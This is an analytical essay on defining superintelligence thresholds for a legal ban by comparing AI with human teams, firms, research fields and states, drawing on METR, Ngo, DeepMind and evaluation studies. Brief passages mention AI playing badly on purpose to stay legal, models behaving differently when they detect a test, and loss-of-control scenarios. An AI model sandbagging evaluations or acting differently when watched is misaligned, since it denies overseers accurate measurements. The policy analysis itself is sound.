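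Arbital cites Kasparov's game against the crowd in support of its point about Go, but the evidence is mixed. Kasparov was not part of the crowd, so the game does not compare a group with its own best member. The crowd also played very well. Kasparov said he had never put as much effort into any other game, and later computer analysis proved that the position after the crowd's 50th move was a draw with best play. In 1996 another champion, Anatoly Karpov, easily beat a crowd of internet voters who had much less organisation behind them.

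Much of that organisation came from one of the four advisers, 15-year-old Irina Krush. She maintained a tree of all the moves under discussion, with everyone's suggestions and refutations, and stronger players began sending her their ideas. The voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. She also recommended the error that lost the game on move 54, which the voters chose even though the other three advisers had all proposed moves that would have held the draw.

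One game is weak evidence, particularly because the voters used chess programs and Kasparov sometimes consulted two other players. But it suggests that humanity's strength as an opponent depends on how people organise themselves.

### Do teams have a general ability?

Anyone who uses a team as a benchmark needs to know whether a team that does well on the tasks observed would also do well on others. Individuals who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern as a single factor, general intelligence. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for the same pattern in groups.

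"Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups" (2010) reports two studies with 699 participants in total. In the first, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation, then played checkers against a computer. One factor explained 43% of the variation in the groups' scores, and the next explained 18%. A group's score on the main factor predicted its success at checkers fairly well (a correlation of 0.52, where 1 would be perfect). The group's average IQ and its highest individual IQ predicted it poorly (0.18 and 0.13, neither statistically significant). The second study, with 152 groups of two to five people and a final architectural design task, gave similar results. Groups did better when their members were good at reading emotions in other people's faces, and worse when a few people did most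 of the talking.

If this is correct, an evaluator could measure a team on a handful of tasks and predict how it would do on many others. But *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021), a review of 14 studies covering 1,359 groups, found that every attempt by independent researchers to reproduce the factor failed wholly or partly, while every attempt by Woolley or her co-authors succeeded. In the pooled data, the factor had a correlation of 0.26 with performance on separate tasks, against 0.06 for members' average IQ. However, the IQ figure came from only five samples, and about 80% of the studies were too small to detect such effects reliably. Earlier reviews of other research put the correlation between average IQ and group performance at 0.28. Two of the independent researchers, Bates and Gupta, found that individual IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups.

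Woolley's side replied with a larger data set. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. The best predictor of that factor was how well members collaborated, followed by individual skill. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) again analyzed data on 1,356 groups and found a more complicated structure, with separate components for memory, attention and reasoning.

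The general factor may also hold only for some kinds of work. According to one analysis described in *High-performing teams*, it appears in tasks such as logic puzzles and numerical reasoning, but performance at planning, creative work and resolving conflicts cannot be reduced to one number. Organisations are worth using as a benchmark mostly because of this second kind of work. Given this and the failed replications, a law that compares AI with a team should probably list the tasks rather than rely on the team's general ability.

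### How much a second person helps

The dispute about the general factor concerns differences between groups, not how much better a group performs than its members do alone. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025) measured this gain directly in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*. In their study, 105 pairs of Australian students, most of whom did not know each other, answered questions alone and then together, and each pair had to agree on an answer. The last column below is a rough calculation of how often a pair would be right if its members made mistakes independently and always agreed on the correct answer when either of them had it.

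| Test | Average member alone | Pair | If either member's right answer always won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trick arithmetic questions | 48% | 70% | 73% |
| Choosing a product to match a customer's wishes | 58% | 74% | 83% |
| Completing abstract patterns | 69% | 80% | 90% |
| Diagnosing an invented virus | 55% | 86% | 80% |
| Australian geography | 71% | 75% | 92% |

The pairs came closest to this calculated score on the arithmetic questions, where a student who sees the catch can show it to the other. They fell furthest short on geography. Two people who disagree about whether New South Wales or Victoria has more inhabitants can't work out the answer by discussing it, and may side with whoever sounds surer. The calculated score is too high because partners tend to miss the same hard questions, but that problem affects every row. On the virus test the pairs beat the calculated score, perhaps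 because one partner remembered symptoms that the other had forgotten, or because they already had some practice.

Blanchard and colleagues compared each pair with the average of its two members. Comparing each pair with its better member would show smaller gains, and the threshold should use that comparison because humans who are free to choose would pick their best person.

*The Cybernetic Teammate*, by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, describes the experiment closest to real expert work. Between May and July 2024, 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble each spent a day developing product ideas for real problems in their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in a pair, with or without an AI tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and one from the commercial side. Expert judges who did not know who had used the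 tool scored the proposals from 1 to 10.

Pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than individuals without AI. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen pair would beat a randomly chosen individual about 57 times in 100, a small gain for twice the labour. Individuals with AI scored 0.37 standard deviations higher than individuals without it, so they did at least as well as pairs without AI. Pairs with AI scored 0.39 above the same baseline, so adding a second person raised the average by almost nothing when AI was available.

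Having a second person may still have helped produce the best proposals. About 6% of proposals from individuals without AI ranked in the best tenth, compared with about 8% from individuals with AI and 15% from pairs with AI. Pairs without AI were also the best at choosing among their own ideas, picking the strongest of their five about half the time, compared with roughly 37% for people with AI.

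The study compared one person using a 2024 model with a team of two. It covered only the early stage of one kind of work and didn't test the AI alone. Still, it shows that a very small team can be a low bar. If a statute says only "a team of experts", a developer could argue that this means twenty people, while a campaigner could argue that it means two.

### Are corporations already superintelligent?

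Kuipers (2012) argues in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* that corporations are artificial intelligent agents that already share the world with people. A corporation gathers information, sets goals, makes plans and uses its resources to carry them out, which fits a standard textbook definition of an agent. It is also distinct from its members. Apple pushed out its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which would have been impossible if they had been the same agent. A corporation can outlive all its employees, so its wealth can compound for far longer than a person's. Kuipers thinks that firms such as Exxon deal with states as equals and are more powerful than most of them. He also counts governments, unions and churches as artificial agents of the same kind.

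Kuipers describes corporations as lacking imagination and does not claim that they are cleverer than people at everything. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, goes further. It argues that many organisations already have more than human intelligence and work to increase it, for example by buying computers and hiring analysts. The post quotes Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher on AI risk, who objects that no organisation is better than even the median human at all the things humans do, and that each is limited by brains that have to fit inside skulls. The post replies that an organisation should be judged only on skills relevant to its goals, so an oil company's inability to compose music doesn't count against it, and that an organisation's computers are as much a part of it as its staff.

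Arbital rejects the inference that superintelligence would be no more dangerous than a company, because corporations lack the properties that make superintelligence worrying. An AI could rewrite the algorithms it thinks with, run much faster than any person, or combine its computing power into one larger mind, whereas a company would have to hire more people and get them to talk. It could also add copies of itself that cooperate perfectly, and so avoid most coordination loss. A corporation also operates among rivals of similar size, governments and trading partners, all run by people who think at the same speed, and its directors can go to prison.

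Whether copies would cooperate perfectly is as uncertain here as in Karnofsky's scenario, but Arbital's conclusion doesn't depend on it, because the speed advantage alone would be unlike anything a corporation has. Much of the disagreement arises because Kuipers is talking about power and Arbital about thinking.

The word "firm" covers both the thinking of a company's staff and the company's influence, so a threshold set at the level of a firm has to say which of these the AI must match. Exxon's influence, for example, comes from oil fields, contracts and legal rights as well as from the people who work there. The writer's point about goals also implies that a comparison with Boeing should use the tasks for which people rely on Boeing, because beating the company at poetry would show nothing of interest.

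### The five units compared

The choice of unit affects which AI systems would count as superintelligent, how early they would qualify, and how much is known about the human performance they are compared with.

| Unit | What an AI that passes it could do | When it would take effect | How well people know the unit's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert team | Replace a specialist group on a project | Earliest | Best, because both sides can do the same task |
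| Firm | Design, make and sell products at scale | Later | Partly: products and accounts are visible, but firms vary enormously |
| Research field | Out-invent a whole discipline | Possibly before the firm | Fairly well for past results, poorly for what it could do next |
| State | Resist or replace the authorities | Late | Poorly, since much is secret and full-scale tests are rare |
| Humanity | Outdo everyone at once | Last | Hardly at all |

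A team-level threshold is the easiest to check, because expert teams are common, but it is also the most likely to ban useful tools. An AI that beats one expert team at tax planning or protein design poses little danger to any government. Meeting the threshold would be little evidence of superintelligence unless it required success against many kinds of team. However, the threshold would take effect while institutions can still easily control the systems it covers.

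The firm is the natural unit for someone who worries mainly about jobs, but most firms are tiny. A benchmark that doesn't specify firm size could mean a corner shop or Microsoft, and Microsoft can do far more on tasks that are easy to divide among many people.

Research fields suit the calculation about independent attempts better than any other unit, since many groups try the same problem and the field succeeds if one of them does. They matter because an AI that could out-invent a field could produce new weapons, or better AI. Another commenter on AI Impacts' survey suggested that an AI would have to match at least a large scientific institute before it could improve itself. The commenter thought that to really change human life, it would have to outdo the last hundred years of science, perhaps 10 to 100 times faster. The comment gives no argument for these numbers. People can estimate a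 rate of discovery from the published record, but they have no comparable way to estimate a state's strategic ability. An AI might also match a research field before it matches a large firm, since much research happens at a desk and a firm also needs factories, suppliers and customers.

The state is the obvious unit for loss of control, but its size is misleading because its strategy comes from a cabinet and a limited number of advisers and officers. If strategy is like Go, a state plans little better than a strong team, and an AI that could out-plan expert teams might already be able to out-plan a government. The state would still have its numbers, legal authority and physical force, but the threshold would be lower than the phrase "defeat a state" suggests. If Barak and Edelman are right that brilliant long-term planning counts for little in a chaotic world, those other advantages matter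 more and the threshold is higher. Nobody has good evidence on which is true, so a drafter who chooses the state should not assume that the threshold is far away.

Humanity as a whole is the worst unit to measure, because it has never worked as one team. The 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and a "World" team involved fewer than one person in 100,000, and even then the result depended on who kept the notes. By the time an AI crossed a threshold set at this level, enforcement would also be too late.

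For a ban meant to prevent loss of control, it is probably best to name the state as the limit and measure the AI against teams and research fields. Those measurements are most informative for tasks that people can divide and check. For strategy, the drafter needs to compare the AI with the best few people available, whatever the size of their organisation.

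## Fixing the size, time and tools of the human side

Comparing an AI with "a research field" or "a team of experts" leaves open how many people take part, how good they are, how long they get and what tools they may use. The same people can perform very differently when conditions like these change.

In July 2025, Google and OpenAI announced that their models had scored 35 out of 42 on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The mathematician Terence Tao then described how human results could change with the contest's rules. Contestants are high-school students who work alone with pen and paper for four and a half hours on each of two days. Tao imagined giving them several days per problem, or textbooks and the internet, or letting the six members of a national team work together. The team leader might drop hints, hand in only the best of six answers,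 or quietly withdraw if none was good. Students who can't always reach bronze under the usual rules might reliably win gold under some of these changes. The blog post *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes Tao's comments in full.

AI models often generate many solutions and submit the one they judge strongest. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* compares this to several students working separately and submitting only their best answer, which would probably raise human scores too. The blog post replies that running many copies should count because AIs can do it in the real world. This seems right for a ban, because the law is concerned with what the system could do. But then the human side should also get its normal advantages, and an organisation's main advantage is teamwork.

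A definite claim of superintelligence must specify the number of people in the comparison, their skill, time and tools, how well they coordinate, the range of tasks, and the copies, computing power and time that the AI gets. Two proposals specify most of these. Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) compares superintelligence with everyone alive, and Genewein and colleagues, writing for Google DeepMind, compare it with a large group of experts.

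| | Ngo | Genewein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 8 billion | Tens of thousands |
| Skill | Everyone alive | Expert level |
| Time | 1 year | 10 years |
| Tools | Not specified | Technology and knowledge of 2010 |
| Coordination | "Working together" | The best the group could hypothetically achieve |
| Tasks | Most cognitive tasks | Virtually all tasks and domains |
| The AI's allowance | Any amount of time, computing power left aside | May consist of millions of instances |

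### Ngo's (t, n) framework

Ngo wanted a scale to replace the yes-or-no question of whether an AI is an AGI. Ngo calls a system a *t*-AGI if it does better than most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. A one-second AGI has to beat people at tasks like recognising objects in pictures. A one-hour AGI has to beat them at exams and most office tasks, and a one-month AGI at founding a startup or making new scientific discoveries. A one-year AGI would have to beat them at basically everything, because people can nearly always split longer projects, such as proving Fermat's last theorem, into shorter pieces.

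To describe superhuman systems, Ngo adds a number of people. A (*t*, *n*)-AGI beats any group of *n* humans who work together on a task for time *t*. Ngo typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI.

The notation would suit a statute, which could specify (1 month, 5) for a small team or (1 year, 10,000) for a firm. An AI that passes at one setting would also pass against a group with fewer people or less time, provided a group can ignore members it doesn't need. But (1 year, 10,000) and (10 years, 1,000) both amount to 10,000 person-years of work, and an AI could pass either one and fail the other.

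Commenters on the post found two gaps that matter to a drafter. One pointed out that 8 billion people can't collaborate on a task for a year, so it is unclear what anyone would measure. Another asked what the humans already know when the timing begins. The physicist Edward Witten can answer some questions about string theory within a second, but only because he has thought about it for decades. The commenter had spent a month or two working out how to think about a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers, and could then answer design questions immediately.

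Ngo replied that a task requiring a month of new lidar research calls for a one-month AGI, and that it would be unfair to quiz an AI on what one expert happens to have worked out. A clause that gives a team "one week" should say whether its members are new to the problem or have already spent years on it, because a court would need that in the text.

### Google DeepMind's research field

Genewein and colleagues define ASI as a system with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest. One ASI may consist of millions of instances working in parallel, and they set the bar at large groups of experts partly to avoid having to distinguish individuals from collectives. They say an ASI should at least reliably outperform "tens of thousands of well-coordinated expert-level humans" who spend ten years on one problem, using the technology and cultural artefacts, such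 as textbooks, of 2010. They compare such a group to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation.

A footnote defines a collective's performance as the best that a large, well-coordinated group recruited from the whole human population could hypothetically achieve, "whether that is via the best individual or an optimally-sized group". So at Go, the group can let its strongest player choose the moves.

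Fixing a date stops the benchmark from rising as people get better tools. Without a fixed date, in the extreme case, humans could match an ASI at any task by building an ASI and asking it. Genewein and colleagues consider ten years from 2010 too short for humans to build an ASI.

But ten years is long enough to build less general AI. AlphaGo, a Go program from DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players in 2016. The company in Arbital's example, which would have lost to the Go champion in 2010, could have won if given several years and a software team. A drafter has to say whether the group may invent new tools along the way. Allowing them makes the group's ability in the tenth year depend on inventions that nobody can predict, while forbidding them excludes much of what research organisations do.

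The 2010 date also gives the AI an advantage, because part of its lead would come from human science published since then. Biologists turned CRISPR into a gene-editing tool in 2012, so the imaginary group would have to invent it, while an AI trained on today's literature would already know about it. That part of the lead will grow over time, and with a fixed date, fairly ordinary systems would eventually count as superintelligent on any task that depends on recent knowledge.

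A "human obsolescence" definition is one way to avoid picking a cutoff date for tools. People may use any tool that exists, including the AI under test, and the AI counts as superintelligent once people working with it do no better than the AI alone. Inspectors could run this comparison without having to imagine how people would perform with 2010 tools. But the bar is lower than outperforming a large organisation, because people stop adding anything roughly when the AI is better than the best available person at each part of the work. Such an AI might still lose to ten thousand experts on a problem where having more people helps. The definition is also met only after human help has become useless, which is late for a law meant to keep humans in charge.

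Genewein and colleagues are slightly inconsistent about size, describing thousands of experts working for years in their summary and tens of thousands working for ten years in their main text. They also say that a system at expert level, but not above it, across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence. Such a system is close to what Aguirre calls full AGI. These inconsistencies do no harm in a research report, which needs only a rough idea of where ASI begins, but in court both sides could quote the report to support their case.

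### Eight billion person-years against a hundred thousand

Converting both definitions to person-years shows how far apart they are:

$$8{,}000{,}000{,}000 \text{ people} \times 1 \text{ year} = 8 \text{ billion person-years}$$

$$10{,}000 \text{ people} \times 10 \text{ years} = 100{,}000 \text{ person-years}$$

Ngo's benchmark is 80,000 times as large, or about 9,000 times if "tens of thousands" means 90,000 people.

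Ngo's benchmark of 8 billion people working for a year is easier to beat in some respects. Some work has to happen in sequence. If a new drug needs five years of trials, each designed from the results of the last, the expert group can finish but the 8 billion can't, because they have only a year. Most of the 8 billion also have no training in any given field.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has the best-known measurements of AI against human working time. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. After that update, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week,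 and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

A working week is about 0.02 person-years. If the trend continued and person-years remained a meaningful scale at much larger sizes, AI would need about 22 more doublings to reach 100,000 person-years, which would take less than seven years. It would need about 39 to reach 8 billion, which would take nearly twelve years. On these assumptions, the 80,000-fold difference between the two definitions amounts to about five years of progress.

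The assumptions are very weak. METR times individual people, and it estimated that only 31 of the 228 tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the version before the update, would take a person eight hours or more. Difficulty for AI also doesn't rise evenly with human time. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed those 228 tasks with data on 26 AIs and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. Nobody knows what the curve looks like at the scale of a research field.

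### One system under different rules

An imaginary developer's AI, using all the company's computers, does 30,000 person-years of expert-quality work in a calendar year, provided many workers can share the work. In this example, an AI passes the threshold if it gets more done than the human side in the time allowed. The first row uses the lowest DeepMind figures, and each later row changes something.

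| Rule | Human side, person-years | AI side, person-years | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 experts, 10 years for both sides | 100,000 | 300,000 | Yes |
| 50,000 experts | 500,000 | 300,000 | No |
| 50,000 experts who lose half their time to coordination | 250,000 | 300,000 | Yes |
| 10,000 experts, each four times as productive through better tools or more skill | 400,000 | 300,000 | No |
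| 10,000 experts, 1 year for both sides | 10,000 | 30,000 | Yes |
| 10,000 experts with 10 years, but the AI must finish ten times faster | 100,000 | 30,000 | No |
| 10,000 experts, but the AI may use only a tenth of the computers | 100,000 | 30,000 | No |
| Everyone alive, 1 year for both sides | 8 billion | 30,000 | No |

The DeepMind wording doesn't settle whether this system passes, because 10,000 and 50,000 are both "tens of thousands". Shortening the time equally for both sides doesn't change the result here, because both outputs shrink by the same proportion. It would matter for work that has to happen in sequence, where speed matters more than the number of workers. The last row favors the humans by treating everybody as an expert, but if only one person in a thousand were an expert, the humans would still do 8 million person-years of work and win easily.

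Requiring the AI to be faster than the humans excludes a system that outperforms them only when given as much time as they have. This requirement makes sense if the fear is that an AI will act before institutions can respond. But it also lets developers keep a slow system that is better than a research field at everything, and they could later run it on faster computers.

### Ideal groups and real ones

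The DeepMind group is better than any organisation that has existed. Real companies can't recruit from all of humanity, and most of their staff work on sales, payroll and maintenance rather than spending ten years on one problem. Rival laboratories in a research field duplicate one another's experiments and hide results until publication. Every real organisation also suffers some coordination loss, while the DeepMind group is as well coordinated as possible and can shrink to whatever size works best.

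An AI could therefore outperform every company and research field in the world and still be below the threshold. In the table, the AI beats 50,000 real experts but loses to 50,000 perfectly organised ones. This matters for a ban meant to prevent loss of control, because real armies, regulators and police would have to stop a dangerous system. A benchmark that assumes perfect organisation would allow some systems that already outmatch them.

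The best recorded performance of real organisations on comparable tasks is probably a better benchmark than an idealised group. Nobody can observe such a group, so a trial would turn into experts arguing about what it might have achieved. Both benchmarks stop the threshold from falling whenever a particular organisation is badly run, as the SEC was when Madoff deceived it.

### Which experts, which tasks and how big a lead

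Ngo doubts that the choice of experts matters much, and METR's data partly support this. METR measures a task's length by the average time of the people who succeeded at it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that an error as large as the typical difference between people would move the AI's time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%, because the tasks would then look harder for humans. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 is a little over four months of progress. That difference is small for forecasting, but a developer whose system is near the threshold could use it to choose whether the system passes.

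The range of tasks can matter more. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. A threshold that covers only work with checkable answers would therefore apply to systems much earlier than one that covers "virtually all" tasks. Under the broader wording, a system could be better at engineering than every company and still be legal because it judges philosophical arguments poorly.

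The law also has to say what counts as winning. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) offers a formula. It sorts tasks into families, and for each family it compares the AI's average quality with that of a group of experts working under the same infrastructure and price limits. Let $D$ be the AI's average lead over the experts, $s$ the standard deviation of that lead from task to task, and $k$ the number of tasks. The AI's margin is

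$$m = \frac{D}{s / \sqrt{k}}$$

and it beats the experts in that family if $m$ reaches a set value, for example 2. The share of families it wins is its coverage. The top level of the scale, superintelligence, requires the AI to win in all of them, and it has to show sustained self-improvement as well.

The margin measures how sure the testers are that the AI is ahead, but it is a poor guide to the size of the lead. Suppose the AI leads by 1 point on a 100-point scale and $s$ is 10. With 100 tasks the margin is 1 and the AI fails, but with 400 tasks it is 2 and the AI passes, although the AI hasn't changed. A statute under which AI must "far exceed" humans should require a minimum lead as well as statistical confidence. The scale's definition also allows the best existing automated system to replace the human experts. The bar would then rise with each better AI, which is the problem the 2010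 date was meant to solve.

### The AI's own budget

Suppose a clause bans any AI that can beat a research field at mathematics, but doesn't specify how much computing power or time the AI gets. A short program could write out every possible proof and pass each to proof-checking software. It would eventually prove any theorem provable in the software's formal system, although most interesting theorems would take it far longer than the age of the universe. Read literally, the clause bans this program. But a developer could also run one copy of a powerful system for an hour, report that it lost to the experts, and continue development.

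Ngo's framework deliberately leaves out computing power. It compares an AI given any amount of time with humans given limited time, because Ngo expects that an AI able to do a task at all will almost always need only a negligible share of the world's computing power. METR's original study had a similar imbalance. According to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, people had at most eight hours, while the models had no time limit and a generous limit on the text they could generate.

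Toby Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) gives some support to Ngo's expectation. It examines how METR's results change with spending. Human output rises steadily, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much in wages as a one-hour task, but each AI improves for a while and then levels off. So for those models, leaving the budget open made less difference than it might seem. Newer models get more out of extra computing power, which makes Ngo's assumption less safe.

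Ord also found that AI's cost for work that takes a human engineer an hour ranged from $0.40 for some models at their most efficient to $350 for OpenAI's o3 at the limit of its ability, compared with about $120 for the engineer. A 2026 reply, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting…*, argues that these figures are far too high because Ord divides the largest budget a model needs for very long tasks by the length of a shorter one. It calculates that successful AI runs near the limit of a model's ability cost about 3% of what a human would. Capping the AI's spending at a quarter of the human cost, or even a thirty-second, left the doubling time at 3.0 to 3.3 months. On software tasks, then, giving both sides the same budget would hardly limit the AI.

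"The same resources" can mean different things. A commenter on Ngo's post suggested describing the AI's side by watts and hours, while another participant preferred the number of computing operations. The smallest DeepMind group has 10,000 people, so an equal-money rule at $120 an hour and 2,000 hours a year gives the AI $24 billion over ten years. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, that pays for about 137,000 chips running continuously. An equal-energy rule gives the AI 200 kilowatts, since a human brain uses 20 watts, and that runs about 200 one-kilowatt chips. Both rules sound fair, but the equal-money rule gives the AI nearly 700 times as much hardware.

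A ban's test for loss of control has to cover everything the developer could run, including on rented computers, even if that makes the comparison with humans unfair. The same model could then be legal at a small company and illegal at a large one, and a thief who copied it onto more machines would change its legal status. A legislature could avoid this by writing a fixed amount of computing power into the test. But hardware keeps getting cheaper, so officials would have to keep raising the figure, as they did with the export controls of the 1990s.

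## Testing AI against teams and firms

Even after a law has fixed the size, time and tools of both sides, inspectors will have few examples of how to run the contest. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests AI systems on building software agents for simulated business clients, describes human comparisons as rare in tests of AI agents. When researchers do recruit people, they usually ask them to work alone.

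In the best-known recent case, Microsoft published a study in *Science* on 22 October 2026 of MAI-DxO, an AI system that asks questions, orders tests and then makes a diagnosis. It was right on 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians who could use textbooks and the internet were right 36% of the time, and those without them 22% (박, *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, 2026). On emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. The tests were all simulated, so they did not establish what would happen to real patients (EconoTimes, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026).

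The bigger problem for an organisational benchmark is that the MAI-DxO study compared an AI organised as a team with doctors who were not working as one. MAI-DxO simulates a panel of clinical experts, according to *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026). The doctors were general practitioners and internists, but 박 cites an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that hospitals give cases this hard to specialists or to several doctors working together.

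Nobody knows how a human panel would have done, but the extremes are easy to calculate. If four physicians each had a 36% chance of finding the right diagnosis, erred independently, and always recognised the right answer when one of them found it, they would be right $1 - 0.64^4 \approx 83\%$ of the time, the same as the AI. If they all missed the same cases, they would stay at 36%. Real generalists would fall somewhere in between, and specialists would probably start from a higher figure. Although the company titled its announcement *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the study can't show whether the system beats four ordinary doctors working together.

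### Recruiting and equipping the human side

A company advertising its AI gains from testing it against weak human opponents. Under a ban on superintelligence, the developer instead gains from strong opponents and from an AI that plays badly, because losing keeps the product legal. The rules of the contest have to guard against both incentives.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting how AI models perform on chemical and biological evaluations, sets out the minimum that developers should report about a human baseline. This includes the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the conditions they worked under and any differences between the human and AI tests. Developers without a human baseline should explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible. This information helps outsiders identify unfair comparisons, though reporting it does not make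 a comparison fair.

Two studies from autumn 2026 recruited individuals carefully for comparison with AI. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgement in designing experiments, used 24 people with research experience directly related to their tasks. It paid each of them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field beforehand, then gave them the same computing power and clock time as the AI. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026), which tests the use of protein design tools, paid 11 researchers with a doctorate or equivalent experience and scored them by the same criteria as the models. Only seven of the 11 met its preferred qualifications, and all 11 together would be enough for only one team of ten.

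Ten qualified people don't automatically make a good team, because strangers still have to work out who is good at what. The student pairs in the study by Blanchard and colleagues were mostly strangers. An inspector would do better to hire existing teams, such as a consultancy's project group or a university laboratory, and to pay them a bonus for winning as well as a fee for taking part, because bored experts make the AI look better than it is.

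Time limits can also unintentionally weaken an organisation in a test. Participants in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* had one, four and two hours for their three tasks, which is reasonable for one person. But a team needs time to divide the work and combine the results, so in an afternoon it may gain nothing from having more people. If the law names a team because teams can do large projects, the test has to last long enough for a large project.

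The studies also differ on whether the humans may use AI. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* prohibited AI assistants and had its participants block AI-generated search results. The experts in *TasteVal* had the same AI coder as the systems they competed with, but had to design the experiments and interpret the results themselves. *AppSci-Bench* let people use an AI coding assistant. For a ban concerned with loss of control, the *AppSci-Bench* rule is the most realistic, since institutions would have their own AI tools.

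### How many attempts each side gets

*TasteVal* compares the AI with the best human attempt at each task, out of at least two. Rules like this can decide the outcome. Suppose the AI and the humans are exactly equally good, so that only luck separates one attempt from another. The AI makes $a$ attempts, the humans make $b$, and each side's best attempt counts. The best attempt overall is equally likely to be any of them, so the AI wins with probability

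$$\frac{a}{a+b}$$

An AI that is only as good as each of two people will beat both of them a third of the time if everyone gets one attempt. If the AI gets ten attempts and each person still gets one, the AI's best attempt will win 83% of the time. The benchmark should therefore fix the number of attempts on both sides. Each side should also have to choose its best attempt without seeing the scores, because in real work an engineer has to choose a bridge design before finding out whether the bridge will stand.

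When software can't score the results, judges have to, and they should not know which side produced each entry, as in the Procter & Gamble experiment. This is harder to hide when one side is entirely AI, because the style, length or speed of its work may reveal the source. An organiser can have a clerk put every entry into the same format, then ask the judges at the end to guess which entries came from the AI. If they guess much better than chance, the blinding failed and the scores are less reliable.

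### Getting the most out of the AI

An AI's score depends heavily on its harness, the software that gives a model tools and steers it through a task. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) gives examples of first results that later work greatly improved. Meta reported that AI models succeeded on 5% of one type of hacking task and 24% of another. Google's Project Zero raised those figures to 100% and 76% with straightforward changes to the harness. On another set of hacking problems, the success rate of the model GPT-4o rose from at most 40% to 92% after five weeks of work.

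Under a ban, a developer has no reason to spend those five weeks. Petrov and Volkov of the AI safety group Palisade Research suggest offering prizes to the outsiders who get the best performance from a model. This would take the job away from the developer, which wants a low score, though the model may still behave differently if it detects signs of a test.

In March 2025, two hacking competitions were opened to AI entrants to test them against human teams. Both were "capture the flag" contests, in which each challenge hides a string of text that players can reach only by defeating a security measure.

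| | AI vs. Humans | Cyber Apocalypse |
|---|---|---|
| Teams registered | 403 | 8,129 |
| Teams that solved at least one challenge | 158 | 3,994 |
| Challenges | 20 | 62 |
| Solved by the best AI | 19 | 20 |
| Final rank of the best AI | 20 | 859 |

The organisers of the first contest, which had a total prize pool of $7,500, chose 20 challenges and expected an AI to solve about half. Four of the seven AI agents solved 19. The developers of the best agent, CAI, had spent about 500 hours on its harness. A single participant who spent 17 hours also solved 19, though more slowly.

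AI agents did much worse in the second contest. One of Palisade's agents, which had solved 19 of 20 challenges a week earlier, solved 5 of 62. About two-thirds of the new challenges required interacting with other computers, and Palisade had not built the agent's harness for that. Anyone who saw only this result would have badly underestimated the model.

CAI's rank also depended on the time limit. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports that CAI was sixth overall after three hours, when its developers paused it, and 20th by the end of the 48 hours. Since the leaderboard ranks faster teams higher when scores are equal, the teams that overtook CAI presumably solved all 20 challenges.

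Petrov and Volkov say the best AI in the second contest outperformed 90% of humans. However, about half the registered teams solved nothing, and among those that solved at least one challenge, the AI was only in the top 21%. The teams were also small. Cyber Apocalypse had 18,369 players, a little over two per team, and the AI ranked 859th among these teams. Both contests used models from early 2025, and today's would rank much higher. But the best human teams in the first contest matched the AIs even on speed, which their members credited to years of professional play. A benchmark team has to come from the top of the rankings.

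### Planning air operations

The US Air Force has tested AI against human planning staff in a series of trials called DASH. The planners had to produce "courses of action", such as which aircraft and weapons to send against which targets. A general told reporters that in the second trial, human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. The AI tools were therefore about 400 times faster per plan, but some of their plans would not have worked, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. The Air Force's own account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, describes the software's accuracy as on par with human performance, which is consistent with that report because human plans also fail.

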